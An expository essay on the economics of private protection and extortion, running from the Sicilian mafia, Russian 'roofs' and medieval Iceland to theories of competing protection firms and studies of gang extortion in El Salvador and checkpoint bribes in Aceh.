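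Towns with divided land scored about 0.7 points higher on the scale, or 0.6 after Bandiera allowed for the share of land under vines, a valuable crop. The difference is sizeable, but land division alone accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation between towns. Bandiera concedes that great landowners may have been better at lobbying for police, which would leave towns of small owners less safe for reasons unrelated to competition among buyers. The survey also cannot separate her explanation from an older one. Gambetta and Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner who investigated Sicily in 1876, both stressed the supply of freelance guards after the barons' armies broke up.

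Pavlov and Sardell report that Dimico and colleagues used court data from 1883 to trace the mafia to areas that grew oranges and lemons. Lemon groves were about thirty times as profitable as grapes or olives and harder to guard. Buonanno and colleagues found that sulphur mines, another source of wealth, predicted mafia activity around 1900. These findings fit a protection business, which needs customers with something to lose, but they fit extortion equally well, because a gang that only threatened people would also go to wealthy areas.

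In 1890s Sicily, landowners, estate managers and local politicians turned to the mafia to resist the Peasant Fasci, socialist organisations that spread through the countryside and demanded better terms for peasants. *Weak States* (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca, 2018) examines whether the Fasci contributed to the mafia's spread. Harsh landlords might have both provoked the peasants and employed mafiosi, so simply comparing places with and without Fasci would prove little. The study therefore uses local differences in rainfall during a severe drought in 1893, which significantly affected where the Fasci formed, to estimate how far they influenced where the mafia was active in 1900. It concludes that the Fasci were partly responsible for the mafia's spread.

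This reasoning assumes that the drought affected the mafia only through the Fasci. The 2017 version of *Weak States* reports that rainfall before and after the critical period had no effect on the mafia's spread, which makes lasting differences between wet and dry places an unlikely explanation. This finding is weaker evidence against the possibility that this exceptional drought also drove hungry people to steal, and so created ordinary demand for guards.

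If the conclusion is right, some buyers paid not only for safety from bandits but also for violence against people who worked their land and wanted a larger share of the harvest. Even if a landlord was fully satisfied with this service, that wouldn't show whether it had any value to the village.

### Roofs in Russia

Russia in the 1990s repeated part of Sicily's history, but much faster. Private property spread quickly after the Soviet Union collapsed, while the police and courts did little to protect it. In *Violent Entrepreneurs* (2002), the sociologist Vadim Volkov described how people turned organised force into regular income. Businesses took on a *krysha*, or "roof", slang for a protector. Some roofs were gangs, often with athletes among their founders. After a 1992 law allowed private security firms, former police and state security officers set up many of them, and serving officers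 also sold protection on the side.

A good roof kept other gangs away and helped its client do business. Volkov found that protectors recovered debts, checked whether a prospective partner was reliable, and dealt with officials on a client's behalf. When two businesses planned a deal, their roofs might meet and vouch for it. If one side then failed to pay, the roofs negotiated over who owed what. These services closely resemble the Neapolitan horse guarantee. They also gave the protector detailed knowledge of his client's affairs, which he could use to demand a share of the profits or of the firm.

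Shopkeepers' opinions give some support to the idea that they were buying a service. Timothy Frye and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya surveyed small shops for *Rackets, Regulation, and the Rule of Law* (2000). According to Bandiera, they sampled 203 shopkeepers in three Russian cities, who regarded protection rackets as substitutes for ineffective police. Pavlov and Sardell add that small businesses also saw the mafia as a substitute for state courts. However, a shopkeeper could hold this view and still hate paying if he had no better option.

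The state could also create demand for racketeers by regulating too heavily. In *Supply, Demand, Connections, Legitimacy*, a thesis on Russia's protection industry, Mohrig (2013) summarises Frye's finding that private protection grew out of heavy regulation as well as weak institutions. Strict rules tend to push businesses into the informal economy, and a trader hiding part of his sales from the authorities cannot easily ask the police for help.

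In Volkov's account, gangs declined partly because licensed firms and state officers could offer similar services with better official connections. Successful gang leaders also bought into legal businesses, which gave them a reason to want secure property and working courts. The state then recovered much of its control over force from around 2000. Mohrig describes an earlier and more sudden end, in which both the rackets and the legal agencies were shut down by 1998 and the industry almost disappeared. That is hard to reconcile with Volkov's account, in which licensed firms took some of the gangs' customers. In both accounts, Russian businesses left the gangs once they had an alternative.

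### Service or extortion?

Franchetti doubted that anyone could separate the harm a payer avoided from the benefit he gained. Where violent men controlled most dealings, paying them could both avert their hostility and win their friendship. A friend of the mafia might get help against competitors, thieves and cheats. Gambetta agreed that the same person could be both victim and accomplice.

Bandiera reconciles the two readings by treating them as successive stages. The mafia first gained power and a violent reputation by enforcing property rights for the upper classes, then used both to extort money. The estate manager's guard could easily have taken that second step. He could earn a salary for occasional visits because people feared him, and the same fear would have let him demand money from a farm that had never asked for his services.

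The price is another sign that protection was no ordinary trade. In a passage from his 1993 book quoted by Mises Daily, Gambetta writes that it varied with the customer's wealth and position, the service, and "the whims of the seller". He still thought the mafia most resembled a business, since mafiosi have clients and do not answer to them as a government answers to citizens. Skaperdas thinks it more closely resembles an early predatory state. A gang with a local monopoly can set both the price and the amount of protection, especially if it does not expect to stay long or its customers cannot afford to move.

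A protected business loses more than the payment. Skaperdas expects owners to invest less and to avoid anything a gang could easily destroy. He grants that a mafia can enforce contracts with penalties no court would impose, but thinks its arbitrariness outweighs this advantage. Ambitious young people may also train for violence instead of starting businesses. A shopkeeper's account of what he got for his money leaves out the investments that other people never made.

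Paolo Pinotti's *The Economic Costs of Organised Crime* (2015) estimates the total loss from organised crime in Apulia and Basilicata, two regions of southern Italy where it had little presence until the 1970s. The paper compares them with a combination of other Italian regions that had closely tracked them before the criminal groups arrived. Over the next thirty years, income per person in Apulia and Basilicata fell about 16 per cent below that of the comparison group. This figure covers everything that changed with the groups' arrival, including murders and the diversion of public money, so it is not the price of protection. But any useful services the groups provided were worth far less than the harm.

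Sicily in the early nineteenth century was different because its landowners could not rely on the police. In a VoxEU summary, Acemoglu and his co-authors write that criminal organisations partly filled the gap left by a weak state, and may then have helped to keep it weak. A landowner outside Palermo in the 1840s who refused a mafioso's protection would have had almost nobody else to call if his cattle disappeared. A builder in Bari in the 1980s could call the Italian police, and may have paid mainly to avoid being harmed by the collector himself.

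## Could competing protection firms keep the peace without a state?

The landowner outside Palermo had only one possible protector. The economist David Friedman (1995) argues in *The Machinery of Freedom*, first published in 1973, that people could do well without a state if they had many protectors to choose from. Friedman is an anarcho-capitalist, meaning he wants private firms to take over everything governments do, including policing and courts. People would pay a firm a regular fee to protect them and recover stolen goods, much as they now pay for insurance, and switch to another firm if the service was poor. On this view, protection is an ordinary good that happens to have had bad suppliers.

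### A stolen television

Friedman illustrates the idea with a burglary. A man comes home to find his television missing. His protection firm, Tannahelp, has camera pictures from the room showing Joe Bock carrying it out. Tannahelp asks Joe to return the television and pay ten dollars for the firm's trouble. Joe says he has never seen it. When Tannahelp threatens to send six large men to get it, Joe replies that his own protection firm, Dawn Defense, will defend his house.

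The firms are in business to make money, which gives them a reason not to fight. Suppose the television is worth 500 dollars, a fight would cost each firm 3,000 in injuries and danger pay, and an arbitrator would charge each of them 100. Even a firm certain to win would spend 3,000 to gain 500. A firm that fought often would have to raise its fees, and it would lose its customers to a cheaper rival. So Tannahelp and Dawn Defense go to an arbitrator. If he clears Joe, Tannahelp pays Joe and Dawn Defense for their trouble. If he finds Joe guilty, Dawn Defense stands aside while Tannahelp collects the television.

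Friedman expects each pair of firms to choose a court before any dispute arises. In a passage that the Libertarian Institute quotes, he says law would then be "produced for profit on the open market". A firm could promise to defend its clients even after a court ruled against them, but this promise would appeal mostly to thieves. Their many disputes would raise the firm's fees, and its honest customers would leave.

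Firms would also have to bargain over the law. Econlib (2008) quotes Friedman's example of a firm whose clients support the death penalty and another whose clients oppose it. If the opponents feel more strongly, the firms agree not to execute anyone, and the other side gets a concession, perhaps on court costs. Friedman told Miller-McCune, in *Imagine There’s No Law; It’s Easy If You Try*, that people who spent more would get better protection, and possibly laws more to their taste, but that this is already true today.

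The sums in the television case omit the effect one fight could have on later disputes. Suppose the two firms' clients have fifty such disputes a year. If one beating persuaded Dawn Defense to give way in all of them, Tannahelp would win its clients 25,000 dollars' worth of goods a year by spending 3,000. Arbitration is cheaper only if Dawn Defense would fight back next time, or if customers would leave a firm that behaved like this.

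Friedman's argument depends on customers being able to switch firms. He guessed that a country the size of the United States would have closer to 10,000 protection firms than three, because police forces that serve a million people already seem too big to be efficient. He conceded that if there were only two or three firms, they might be able to conspire to become a government.

### Nozick's path to a state

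Robert Nozick thought only one protection firm would remain in each area. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he tried to show that a state could grow out of such a market without anyone planning it or violating anyone's rights. He started with people who have rights but no government. Neighbours promise to defend each other, but then everyone is always on call, and a quarrelsome member can draw everyone else into his disputes. They therefore hire professionals, and soon several firms are selling protection in the same area.

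When clients of two firms quarrel, the firms may disagree about who is right and fight over it. If one firm usually wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each firm wins near its own base, clients move or change firms until a border separates the two firms' territories. If the firms are evenly matched, they tire of fighting and agree to obey a common judge. In every case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of enforcement, which Nozick called the dominant protective association.

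Nozick's reasoning depends on a feature of protection that most goods lack: its value depends heavily on how strong the seller is compared with its rivals. A firm is of little use to a customer whose opponent has hired a stronger one, so customers flock to whichever firm they expect to win. This is a serious problem for Friedman if firms settle disputes by fighting, but much less of one if they arbitrate, because two firms that obey the same judge can still compete on price. Nozick counted such firms as one system, but customers who can switch between them still have a choice of seller.

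Some people will prefer to enforce their own rights. Nozick argued that anyone may resist punishment by an unreliable procedure, and that the dominant association may resist it on its clients' behalf. The association therefore forbids these independents to punish its clients by methods it distrusts. Everyone has the same right to forbid such methods, but only the association is strong enough to enforce that right. Nozick called the result an ultraminimal state, which has a monopoly on force but protects only people who pay.

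The last step is compensation, since Nozick held that people who ban a risky activity must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. Suppose an independent farmer spends 30 a year enforcing his own rights, and the association could protect him in disputes with its clients for 80. It bans his methods and offers him this protection for 30, while its clients pay the other 50. Once it protects everybody in its territory, it is a minimal state. Nozick did not expect many clients to quit to get the cheaper rate, because the association would protect independents only against its own clients, not against one another.

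The economist Murray Rothbard objected in 1977 that the farmer may value his independence, in which case the association's protection doesn't compensate him for losing it. Only the farmer knows how much he would accept, but the association doesn't ask him. The clients may object too, since they have to pay for somebody else's protection, and Nozick rejects taxing some people to help others. He would answer that the clients owe the farmer this compensation for banning his methods. This answer works only if the ban was permissible.

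Roy Childs, another libertarian critic, argued the same year that Nozick's process could run in reverse. If a new firm copies the association's procedures exactly, the association has no grounds to ban it, because it can hardly call its own methods unreliable. As more such firms open, the monopoly disappears. Nozick could reply that the association would defeat the new firm in a fight, but then its monopoly would rest on strength alone.

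Both critics challenge the state's right to rule, which was Nozick's main concern. Their objections do not make a dominant association less likely to emerge, since an association that refused to compensate anyone would be just as strong.

### From arbitration to a cartel

In *Law as a Public Good*, Cowen (1992) argued that even a peaceful market for protection might not stay competitive. Protection firms need agreements with one another because any firm's clients may come into conflict with another's. This makes protection a network industry, like telephones, in which a firm can offer little unless it is connected to the others. A newcomer without arbitration agreements would have to fight other firms to settle its customers' disputes with their clients.

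Suppose ten equal-sized firms each spend 90 a year protecting a customer and charge 100, then agree to charge 150. In most trades, one of them would soon cut its price to 140 and win customers from the rest. In the protection market, the other nine can refuse to arbitrate with the price-cutter, leaving its clients no peaceful way to settle disputes with nine-tenths of the population. Firms that can punish a member for ignoring verdicts can also punish it for ignoring the agreed price. If they can't punish members, any firm can defy the arbitrators. Cowen concluded that the market would be either violent or a cartel, and a cartel that decides who may use force is very close to a state. He wrote in his *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* that Friedman "wishes to have it both ways".

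The economist Bryan Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, called this a major contribution because critics of anarchism had often predicted collusion but seldom explained why it would happen.

Friedman replied in 1994 that protection firms need not belong to a single network that could expel them. Each pair of firms has its own contract, which saves both firms money. In the television example, a cartel member that honors the boycott loses an extra 2,900 dollars each time it fights over a dispute instead of going to arbitration. Each firm would therefore prefer to leave the boycott to the others. A firm that protects criminals is different because it loses customers even without a boycott.

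Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, generalized this reply by distinguishing agreements that enforce themselves from those that do not. Driving on the left is self-enforcing because nobody gains by driving on the right while everyone else keeps left. Under a price-fixing agreement, however, each firm gains by undercutting the others while they hold to the agreed price. Caplan and Stringham consider arbitration self-enforcing, so firms that manage to arbitrate may still fail to fix prices.

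They support this with the history of networks before and after antitrust law, including the clearing systems through which banks settle payments with each other. The Suffolk Bank of Boston ran such a system in nineteenth-century New England, and some member banks resented its strict rules and high-handed manner. These banks helped found a rival, the Bank of Mutual Redemption, and many of Suffolk's clients moved to it when it opened in 1858.

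An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the Suffolk Bank could not send armed men to close its rival, whereas a cartel of protection firms could. If the cartel won, it would end the price-cutting and gain the price-cutter's customers. Arbitration is also less self-enforcing than driving on the left. Dawn Defense loses little by giving up Joe's television, but it has good reason to defy a verdict that would ruin its largest customer. If the other firms can make it obey, they can use the same method to protect a cartel. This supports Cowen and Daniel Sutter's argument in *The Costs of Cooperation* (1999) that a society good at enforcing useful cooperation will also be good at enforcing harmful cooperation. They defended this position against Caplan and Stringham in 2005.

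Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, agreed with Friedman that outlaw firms would probably lose customers even without much coordination against them, and with Caplan that network effects might be weak. He still considered collusion a serious danger and proposed antitrust regulation for private law. But a regulator strong enough to break up an alliance of armed firms would closely resemble a state.

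### Medieval Iceland

Friedman found a historical case in Iceland, which he described in a 1979 article and later in his book. Norse settlers began arriving around 870. By about 930 they had set up a government without a king, which *Viking Age Iceland* (Byock 2022) says began with roughly thirty-six chieftaincies. The country had assemblies, courts and a lawspeaker who recited the law, but no police. A man who won his case had to enforce the verdict himself or find someone else to do it.

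A chieftaincy consisted of legal rights, chiefly the rights to vote on laws and appoint judges, and its owner could sell it or give it away. A farmer chose a chieftain by declaring himself a follower, and could switch to another. Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, notes that from about 965 a farmer could normally choose only among the chieftains in his own quarter of Iceland.

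Farmers could also sell their legal claims. If a rich man killed a poor man's brother, he owed the poor man compensation. A victim too weak to collect could transfer the claim to someone stronger, who prosecuted the case and kept some or all of the money. A killer who still refused to pay became an outlaw, and anyone could kill him without penalty. Friedman regards transferable claims as an answer to the charge that private justice protects only the strong. The victim might get very little, but people who attacked the poor still had to pay.

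The historian Jón Viðar Sigurðsson, in *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland*, confirms that chieftains competed for followers by protecting them. But this competition did not have the effect Friedman predicts for firms like Dawn Defense. Whether a follower was in the right was secondary, and a chieftain who refused to help him risked losing other followers. Mediators usually kept the peace at the next stage by persuading the chieftains to accept arbitration. Other chieftains took part in about three-quarters of the arbitrations Sigurðsson studied, because the parties wanted judges at least as powerful as themselves.

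A dispute from around 1180 shows what that power could do. The wife of the chieftain Páll Sölvason tried to gouge out the eye of another chieftain, Hvamm-Sturla, and wounded his face. Páll's side allowed Sturla to set his own compensation, and he demanded the equivalent of 240 cows. Páll turned to Jón Loftsson, the most powerful chieftain in Iceland, who made Sturla accept an eighth of that. Jón also gave Sturla presents and took his son Snorri as a foster child, so Sturla could back down with honour. Nobody fought, as Friedman would expect, but the settlement depended a good deal on one man's superior strength.

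Arbitration did not always work. Sturla's quarrel with the chieftain Einarr Þorgilsson lasted about fourteen years. Einarr looted and burned Sturla's farm, one arbitration after another failed, and the two men fought a battle in 1171. They made peace the next year, after Jón and another leading chieftain judged the case.

### Who could leave?

Gogłoza objects that few Icelanders had the choice of protector that the market reading requires. In the early twelfth century, Iceland had about 60,000 people, of whom 4,560 were farmers with full rights. Servants and other household members automatically followed the householder's chieftain, and tenants whose landlord was a chieftain felt strong pressure to follow him. The archaeologist Orri Vésteinsson thinks tenants were only technically free, although Sigurðsson considers them fairly independent and estimates that they made up no more than a quarter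 of farmers.

The figure of 4,560 understates the size of the group, because most of the other 55,000 people were the wives, children and servants of some householder. Jakobsson (2016), in *From Charismatic Power to State Power*, thinks these farmers were probably a large majority of all farmers. A chieftain had, on average, a little over a thousand potential customers in his quarter of the island, but many people under his protection had no say in the choice of chieftain.

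Foreign merchants had more freedom than anyone else. Chieftains tried to dictate the price of imported goods, but a merchant who disliked the terms could sail on to another harbour, and historians have identified twenty-three landing places from before about 1180. A chieftain with a bad reputation went without the luxuries he needed as gifts to win followers.

### From thirty-six chieftaincies to one king

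The system lasted for more than three hundred years, until Icelanders accepted the king of Norway's rule in 1262–1264. Over that time, the chieftaincies passed into fewer hands. In 1190, Guðmundr Þorvaldsson, who controlled two of them, abolished the spring assembly in Eyjafjörður, in the north. Jakobsson writes that Guðmundr presented himself as a better guarantor of peace than the courts. Kristinsson (2002), in *Sagas and politics in 13th century Borgarfjörður*, counts only four regional principalities before about 1200, but by 1220 six powerful families had divided most of the island, and they then fought one another for decades.

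This is close to what Nozick predicted. A dominant protector emerged in each region, borders formed between them, and the fighting ended when they accepted a common superior. It fits Cowen's cartel less well. Leading families intermarried and sent each other armed help, but they formed rival blocs and never united to fix the terms of protection for the whole country.

Friedman can point out that concentration took more than two centuries, which is longer than most governments last. He also calculated that even in the violent final decades, the yearly rate of killings and executions was about the same as the US murder rate in the 1970s. But his figures come from sagas, which may omit the deaths of unimportant people.

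Defenders of the Icelandic system also blame the tithe, a church tax that the assembly adopted in 1096 or 1097 and Iceland's first real tax. The libertarian philosopher Roderick Long argues that chieftains who owned churches gained an income that farmers could not take away by choosing another chieftain. *Viking Age Iceland* likewise links the rise of the great chieftains to wealth from church property. If this is right, competition failed after chieftains began collecting money from people who could not stop paying by switching chieftains. But the tithe cannot be the whole explanation, because chieftaincies were for sale long before the tithe, and nothing prevented one man from acquiring several.

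For most of the period, a chieftain's fighters were also his customers. He had no standing army, and farmers who left him took their weapons with them, so their freedom to leave limited his charges and made it harder for him to conquer his neighbours. Friedman's market needs a similar constraint to keep fighting expensive, along with enough independent firms that a dissatisfied customer has a real alternative. Customers must also be able to switch without the losses a tenant would face if switching meant losing his farm, and the remaining firms must not be allies. After 1190, for example, a farmer in Eyjafjörður could still look for another chieftain in the northern quarter, but the lord of neighbouring Skagafjörður was sending soldiers to Guðmundr.

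## What happens when protectors compete by force?

While six families fought for control of thirteenth-century Iceland, the islanders had to support six armed followings, although one could have kept order more cheaply. Lane thought that protection in general costs less with a single protector, because rivals in the same territory must each pay for defence against the others. In a note to *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, he conceded that, put crudely, this meant only that military spending was higher in times of civil war. It is harder to say how large a territory one protector can serve before two would be cheaper.

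Some costs of protection grow more slowly than the territory protected. A square territory 100 kilometres across has 400 kilometres of border to guard and 10,000 square kilometres of land to tax. Doubling its width would double the border and quadruple the land. But its troops would have further to march to reach a raid or a revolt, and its ruler would know less about what his officers were doing. Changes in weapons and transport shift this balance, which is why Lane thought the natural monopoly had grown since the Middle Ages.

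Lane's remark that atomic weapons might make the whole world one natural monopoly fits this reasoning. An army on the border cannot stop missiles, so a state can do little to keep them out except threaten to retaliate. A single world protector would not have to pay for rival arsenals. Several states have held atomic weapons ever since, and none has absorbed the others. This doesn't refute Lane, because his claim was about cost. Unlike two water companies with duplicate pipes, two armed states can seldom merge unless one submits, and a war to decide which one might destroy everything they were fighting over.

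Rivalry can therefore last a long time even when it is very wasteful. In *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, Konrad and Skaperdas (2006) built a model to work out the extent of this waste, in which people choose whether to farm, rob, guard, fight or rule.

### Peasants and bandits

In a model of 1,000 people with no government, each person becomes a peasant or a bandit. A peasant divides one unit of effort between farming and guarding her harvest. If she spends a share x on guarding, she grows 1 − x and keeps a share p(x) of it, and bandits take the rest. In the simplest case, p(x) = x, so a peasant who spends 30 per cent of her effort on guarding grows 0.7 and keeps 30 per cent of that, or 0.21.

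A peasant's income is x(1 − x), which is highest when x is one half, where she grows 0.5 and keeps 0.25. People switch between farming and banditry until both yield the same income, which happens when there is one bandit for every peasant. The 500 peasants grow 250 between them, a quarter of the 1,000 that the whole population could grow without theft. Two-thirds of the loss comes from the bandits, who grow nothing, and the rest from the time peasants spend on guarding.

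### A single ruler

Guarding takes less effort when people do it together. In Konrad and Skaperdas's example, one full-time guard for every four peasants protects each peasant as well as she could protect herself by spending half her effort on guarding. A ruler can hire guards, pay them what a peasant earns, and profit from the saving.

Suppose the ruler is no better than the bandits at taking grain. A peasant still spends half her effort protecting her crop, now against him, and still ends up with 0.25. With 800 peasants and 200 guards, banditry stops altogether and output rises to 400. Each of them receives 0.25, the same as without a ruler, and he keeps the remaining 150.

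Konrad and Skaperdas think a ruler would probably be better than bandits at taking grain, because he is better organised. In another example, a peasant who spends a share x of her effort resisting the ruler keeps only a share x² of her crop. She does best by spending two-thirds of her effort on resistance. She then grows a third of a unit and keeps four-ninths of it, which is 4/27, or about 0.15. With 900 peasants and 100 guards, output is 300, which is more than in anarchy, but the ruler keeps about 152 and everyone else is worse off.

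These figures leave out the ruler's elite corps, which supervises the guards and helps collect his takings. Konrad and Skaperdas call its members praetorians, after the Roman emperors' bodyguards. They grow nothing, and if they make up more than a sixth of the population, output is lower than in anarchy. With 180 praetorians, for example, there are 738 peasants and 82 guards, and output is 246. The ruler still keeps about 98, so he has no reason to give up his position.

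This contradicts the economists Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an interest in raising his subjects' output. The ruler in the model also wants higher output, but he cannot commit to taking less. If his subjects trusted him, 500 of them could farm full-time while the other 500 guarded the crops, and output would be 500. He could give each of the 1,000 people 0.3 and keep 200. But a peasant who stopped resisting could not hold him to the bargain at harvest.

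### Rival lords

A ruler who makes 150 where everyone else makes 0.25 will attract competitors. Konrad and Skaperdas therefore let anyone in their model become a lord, and return to the simpler case in which lords are no better than bandits at taking grain. Each lord hires guards against bandits and warriors against the other lords, and the number of peasants he controls depends on how many warriors he has compared with his rivals. When one lord hires more warriors, the others do the same, so they all end up with the same shares as before while fewer people farm.

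New lords keep appearing as long as lords earn more than farmers. By the time this stops, a lord earns little more than 0.25, like everyone else, so the 1,000 people have only about 250 to share, which is what they produced in anarchy. The guards still suppress banditry, but the lords, warriors and praetorians now use up almost all of the 150 that this saved. If the lords could take grain as effectively as the ruler in the harsher example, everyone would end up with about 0.15, and output would be only about 148.

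Competition between the lords destroys their profit. In Lane's terms, it turns tribute into a cost of protection. But competition does not make the peasants poorer. A peasant gets 0.25 whether there is one lord or twenty, because her income depends only on how well she can resist.

Military technology affects how much lords waste in competing, as well as the size of their territories. In Konrad and Skaperdas's examples, when adding a few warriors gains a lord more land, lords hire more warriors and fewer guards, and both the number of peasants and the lords' profits fall.

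The number of lords also matters. Each lord needs the same fixed staff of praetorians however small his territory, which limits how many lords a country can support. If the staff is so large that a second lord could not cover his costs, the first has no rivals and keeps his profit, as in Lane's natural monopoly. The near-total waste in the model arises only where many lords can make a living.

### Why villages struggle to defend themselves

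Peasants could keep a common watch without paying a lord. With the same figures, the best arrangement is for each villager to give a quarter of her effort to the common watch and an eighth to guarding her own crop. She would then have 0.39, far more than in anarchy.

But nobody can make a villager contribute to the watch. In a village of ten, someone who spends an extra hour on watch gives up the whole hour and gets a tenth of the benefit. Each villager therefore gives only 1/400 of her effort, and they end up with about 0.27 each. Smaller villages do better because each member gets a larger share of the benefit of her own work, so self-governing groups in the model are as small as a common watch allows.

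An income of 0.27 is better than the 0.25 a villager could have under a lord, so these villages could survive if bandits were the only danger. They fail when there are lords nearby, because they then also need enough fighters to keep the lords out. Konrad and Skaperdas make this easier for the village by assuming that villagers share the burden equally and nobody shirks. With two rival lords, each villager in their example still has to spend half her effort fighting outsiders, which leaves her with less than 0.25. The same is true with more lords and for a village of any size, so nobody has a reason to found one.

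Konrad and Skaperdas found no case in which self-governing communities could last alongside lords, but they proved this only for one set of equations and do not rule out a different result under others. They mention the city-states of early Mesopotamia, ancient Greece and late medieval Italy as possible exceptions, although most people in those cities had no political rights. Distance can also protect a community in place of warriors. Icelandic farmers did without a king for more than three centuries, but an ocean separated them from the nearest one.

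### People who cannot leave

The waste in the model depends heavily on the assumption that peasants cannot move. If they could move to another estate, a lord could attract them by taking less, and what he gave up would go to peasants instead of warriors. Konrad and Skaperdas accept that governments have sometimes competed for people in this way, but consider it much less common historically than fighting over territory, since even free peasants usually had nowhere better to go.

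A lord's offer to take less must also be credible. Suppose he attracts settlers to empty land by promising to take a tenth of their harvest. Once they have built houses and cleared fields, he can demand half. If they have no court to appeal to and would lose everything by leaving, they should expect this from the start. Konrad and Skaperdas argue that, in such conditions, what people pay depends on how much force each side can use, regardless of what the lord promised.

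Lane's examples of runaway serfs and smuggled salt suggest that leaving was often difficult but possible. The easier it is to leave, the less the model applies. On the other hand, the model understates the losses from war, because it includes only the grain that warriors would otherwise have grown and leaves out killing and burning.

### Plunderers who bring in customers

Lords hire warriors because other lords do. Plunderers and protectors also create work for one another, as in Mehlum and colleagues' model of weak states, where every armed man chooses between plundering and selling protection.

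Suppose there are 100 shops and 60 armed men, who can be plunderers or protectors. Each plunderer robs one unprotected shop, taking goods worth 10 and destroying goods worth another 20. Plunderers also share a smuggling trade worth 200 in total, which protectors must stay out of. Each protector keeps one shop safe. The numbers settle at 40 plunderers and 20 protectors. The 80 unprotected shops each face an even chance of losing 30, so a shop will pay 15 for protection. A plunderer also makes 15, with 10 from robbery and 5 from smuggling, so no armed man gains by changing sides.

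Then 30 more men come home from a war. The numbers settle at 20 plunderers and 70 protectors. Only 30 shops lack protection, and each has a two in three chance of being targeted, so the price of protection rises to 20. Plunderers also make 20, because fewer of them share the smuggling. There are half as many robberies as before, but the shops' total losses have risen from 1,500 to 2,000, and every armed man earns more than he did.

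Unlike new bakers, 30 new protectors help the competitors already in business. The few remaining plunderers concentrate on the shopkeepers who still have no guard, and those shopkeepers become desperate to hire one. Mehlum and colleagues call this the "protection screw". They warn that a decline in plunder, like the one Russia had seen, does not necessarily mean that insecurity costs a society less.

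The result depends on the smuggling trade, without which extra men would leave each man's income unchanged. It also depends on having at least about 47 armed men to begin with in this example, because with fewer, nobody would find protection worth selling. The economist Paul Collier found that crime in Uganda tended to rise when demobilised soldiers without land came home, and to fall when the returning soldiers had land. This supports the model's starting point, that men turn to violence for lack of other work, but it doesn't test whether their arrival raises the price of protection.

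### A truce in El Salvador

Prices are hard to study because gangs and their victims rarely publish accounts. One large distributor of medicines and consumer goods in El Salvador kept unusually good records. Its drivers had to phone a company security team before paying a gang, and the team confirmed the sum with the gang's representative and recorded it. *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 50,000 of these payments, made between 2012 and 2019. The average payment was about 8 dollars. Trucks that had to pay were charged about 16 dollars a day, roughly half the daily cost of a driver.

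Two gangs in El Salvador, MS-13 and Barrio 18, were fighting over territory where they could extort businesses. In 2015 the country had 103 murders per 100,000 people, the highest rate in the world. On 26 March 2016, the gangs' leaders unexpectedly announced that they would respect each other's territory. They set up a twelve-member committee to handle disputes, much as a cartel of firms might. The murder rate fell by nearly half over the next three months and stayed low.

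Konrad and Skaperdas's model suggests that such a pact would reduce waste, but it gives no reason for the price to change. To see whether the price did change, Brown and colleagues compared municipalities where both gangs had been committing murders with municipalities where one gang had committed nearly all of them. The pact should have made little difference where there was only one gang, and the number of gang murders there hardly changed. Payments had followed similar trends in both groups before the pact, but afterwards they rose by 20 to 25 per cent more in the places that the gangs had fought over.

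The main estimate is an increase of 22.5 per cent, with a standard error of almost 10 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger, though its direction is more certain. When Brown and colleagues identified contested places by where imprisoned gang members had lived, instead of by who had committed the murders, they found increases of 24 to 29 per cent.

The gangs asked for more money each time they stopped a truck, but did not stop trucks more often. Gang-related arrests for making threats rose, while other arrests for threats did not. Brown and colleagues conclude that members who no longer had to fight the other gang spent more time collecting payments. The researchers also checked whether peace had made customers richer, which would have let the gangs charge more, but found no significant change in household incomes or in the brightness of towns at night. Any economic gain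 from the truce was therefore too small or too slow to show up in the study period.

The distributor paid less during the war because the gangs were busy, not because it could choose between them. Both before and after the pact, it had to pay whichever gang controlled the street.

Other people bore much of the increase. Wholesale costs rose by 12 per cent for the shops nearest to where trucks had to pay, and retail prices for medicines rose by 8 per cent. Hospital visits for chronic illnesses that patients control with medicine rose by 9 per cent, as one would expect if some people could no longer afford treatment.

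A simple comparison between municipalities would have suggested the opposite, because the distributor paid more where the gangs competed. Gangs fight hardest over the most valuable places, where they can also charge more. The pact is much better evidence because it changed how much the gangs competed without changing how rich each place was.

The same pattern appears in the drug market on Merseyside, the English county around Liverpool. *Criminal Property Rights Suppress Violence in Urban Drug Markets* (Campana, Giovannetti and colleagues, 2025) uses police records of 134 organised crime groups there. The areas with the most drug dealing had the most groups and the most violence by their members. In areas with a moderate amount of dealing, a single group tended to stay in control for longer and there was less violence. This fits the idea that territory is more peaceful under a settled monopoly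 than when groups contest it, but the study is descriptive, and it measures a territory's value by recorded drug offences, which partly depend on where the police look.

A gang without rivals in a district may also start to govern it. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2021) examines this kind of criminal government in Medellín, Colombia. We cannot tell from a record of payments alone whether residents get anything in return.

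### Paying at every checkpoint

The Salvadoran distributor paid the one gang that held the street, but a customer who has to pay several protectors on the same journey may be better off if those protectors combine.

Truck drivers in the Indonesian province of Aceh were in this position in 2005. Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, sent surveyors with them on 304 trips. Drivers usually travelled with an assistant, so the surveyors attracted little notice. They saw more than 6,000 illegal payments to soldiers, police and weigh station staff. The payments came to about 40 dollars a trip, or 13 per cent of the trip's cost. Officers at checkpoints almost never mentioned an offence. Drivers who refused to pay risked a beating, a delay or a ticket that would make them lose several days' work.

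Olken and Barron treat each checkpoint as a small monopoly. Suppose the number of trucks on a road falls steadily as the total charge rises, until nobody drives at 100 dollars. A single checkpoint would earn the most by charging 50 dollars. Four checkpoints that set their charges separately would charge 20 each, so a driver would pay 80 in total. With nine checkpoints, each would charge 10, and a driver would pay 90. An officer who raises his charge keeps all the extra money, but the other officers bear most of the loss when drivers stay away. A commander who set every charge himself would count the losses at all the checkpoints, so he would charge each truck 50 dollars in total, however many checkpoints he had.

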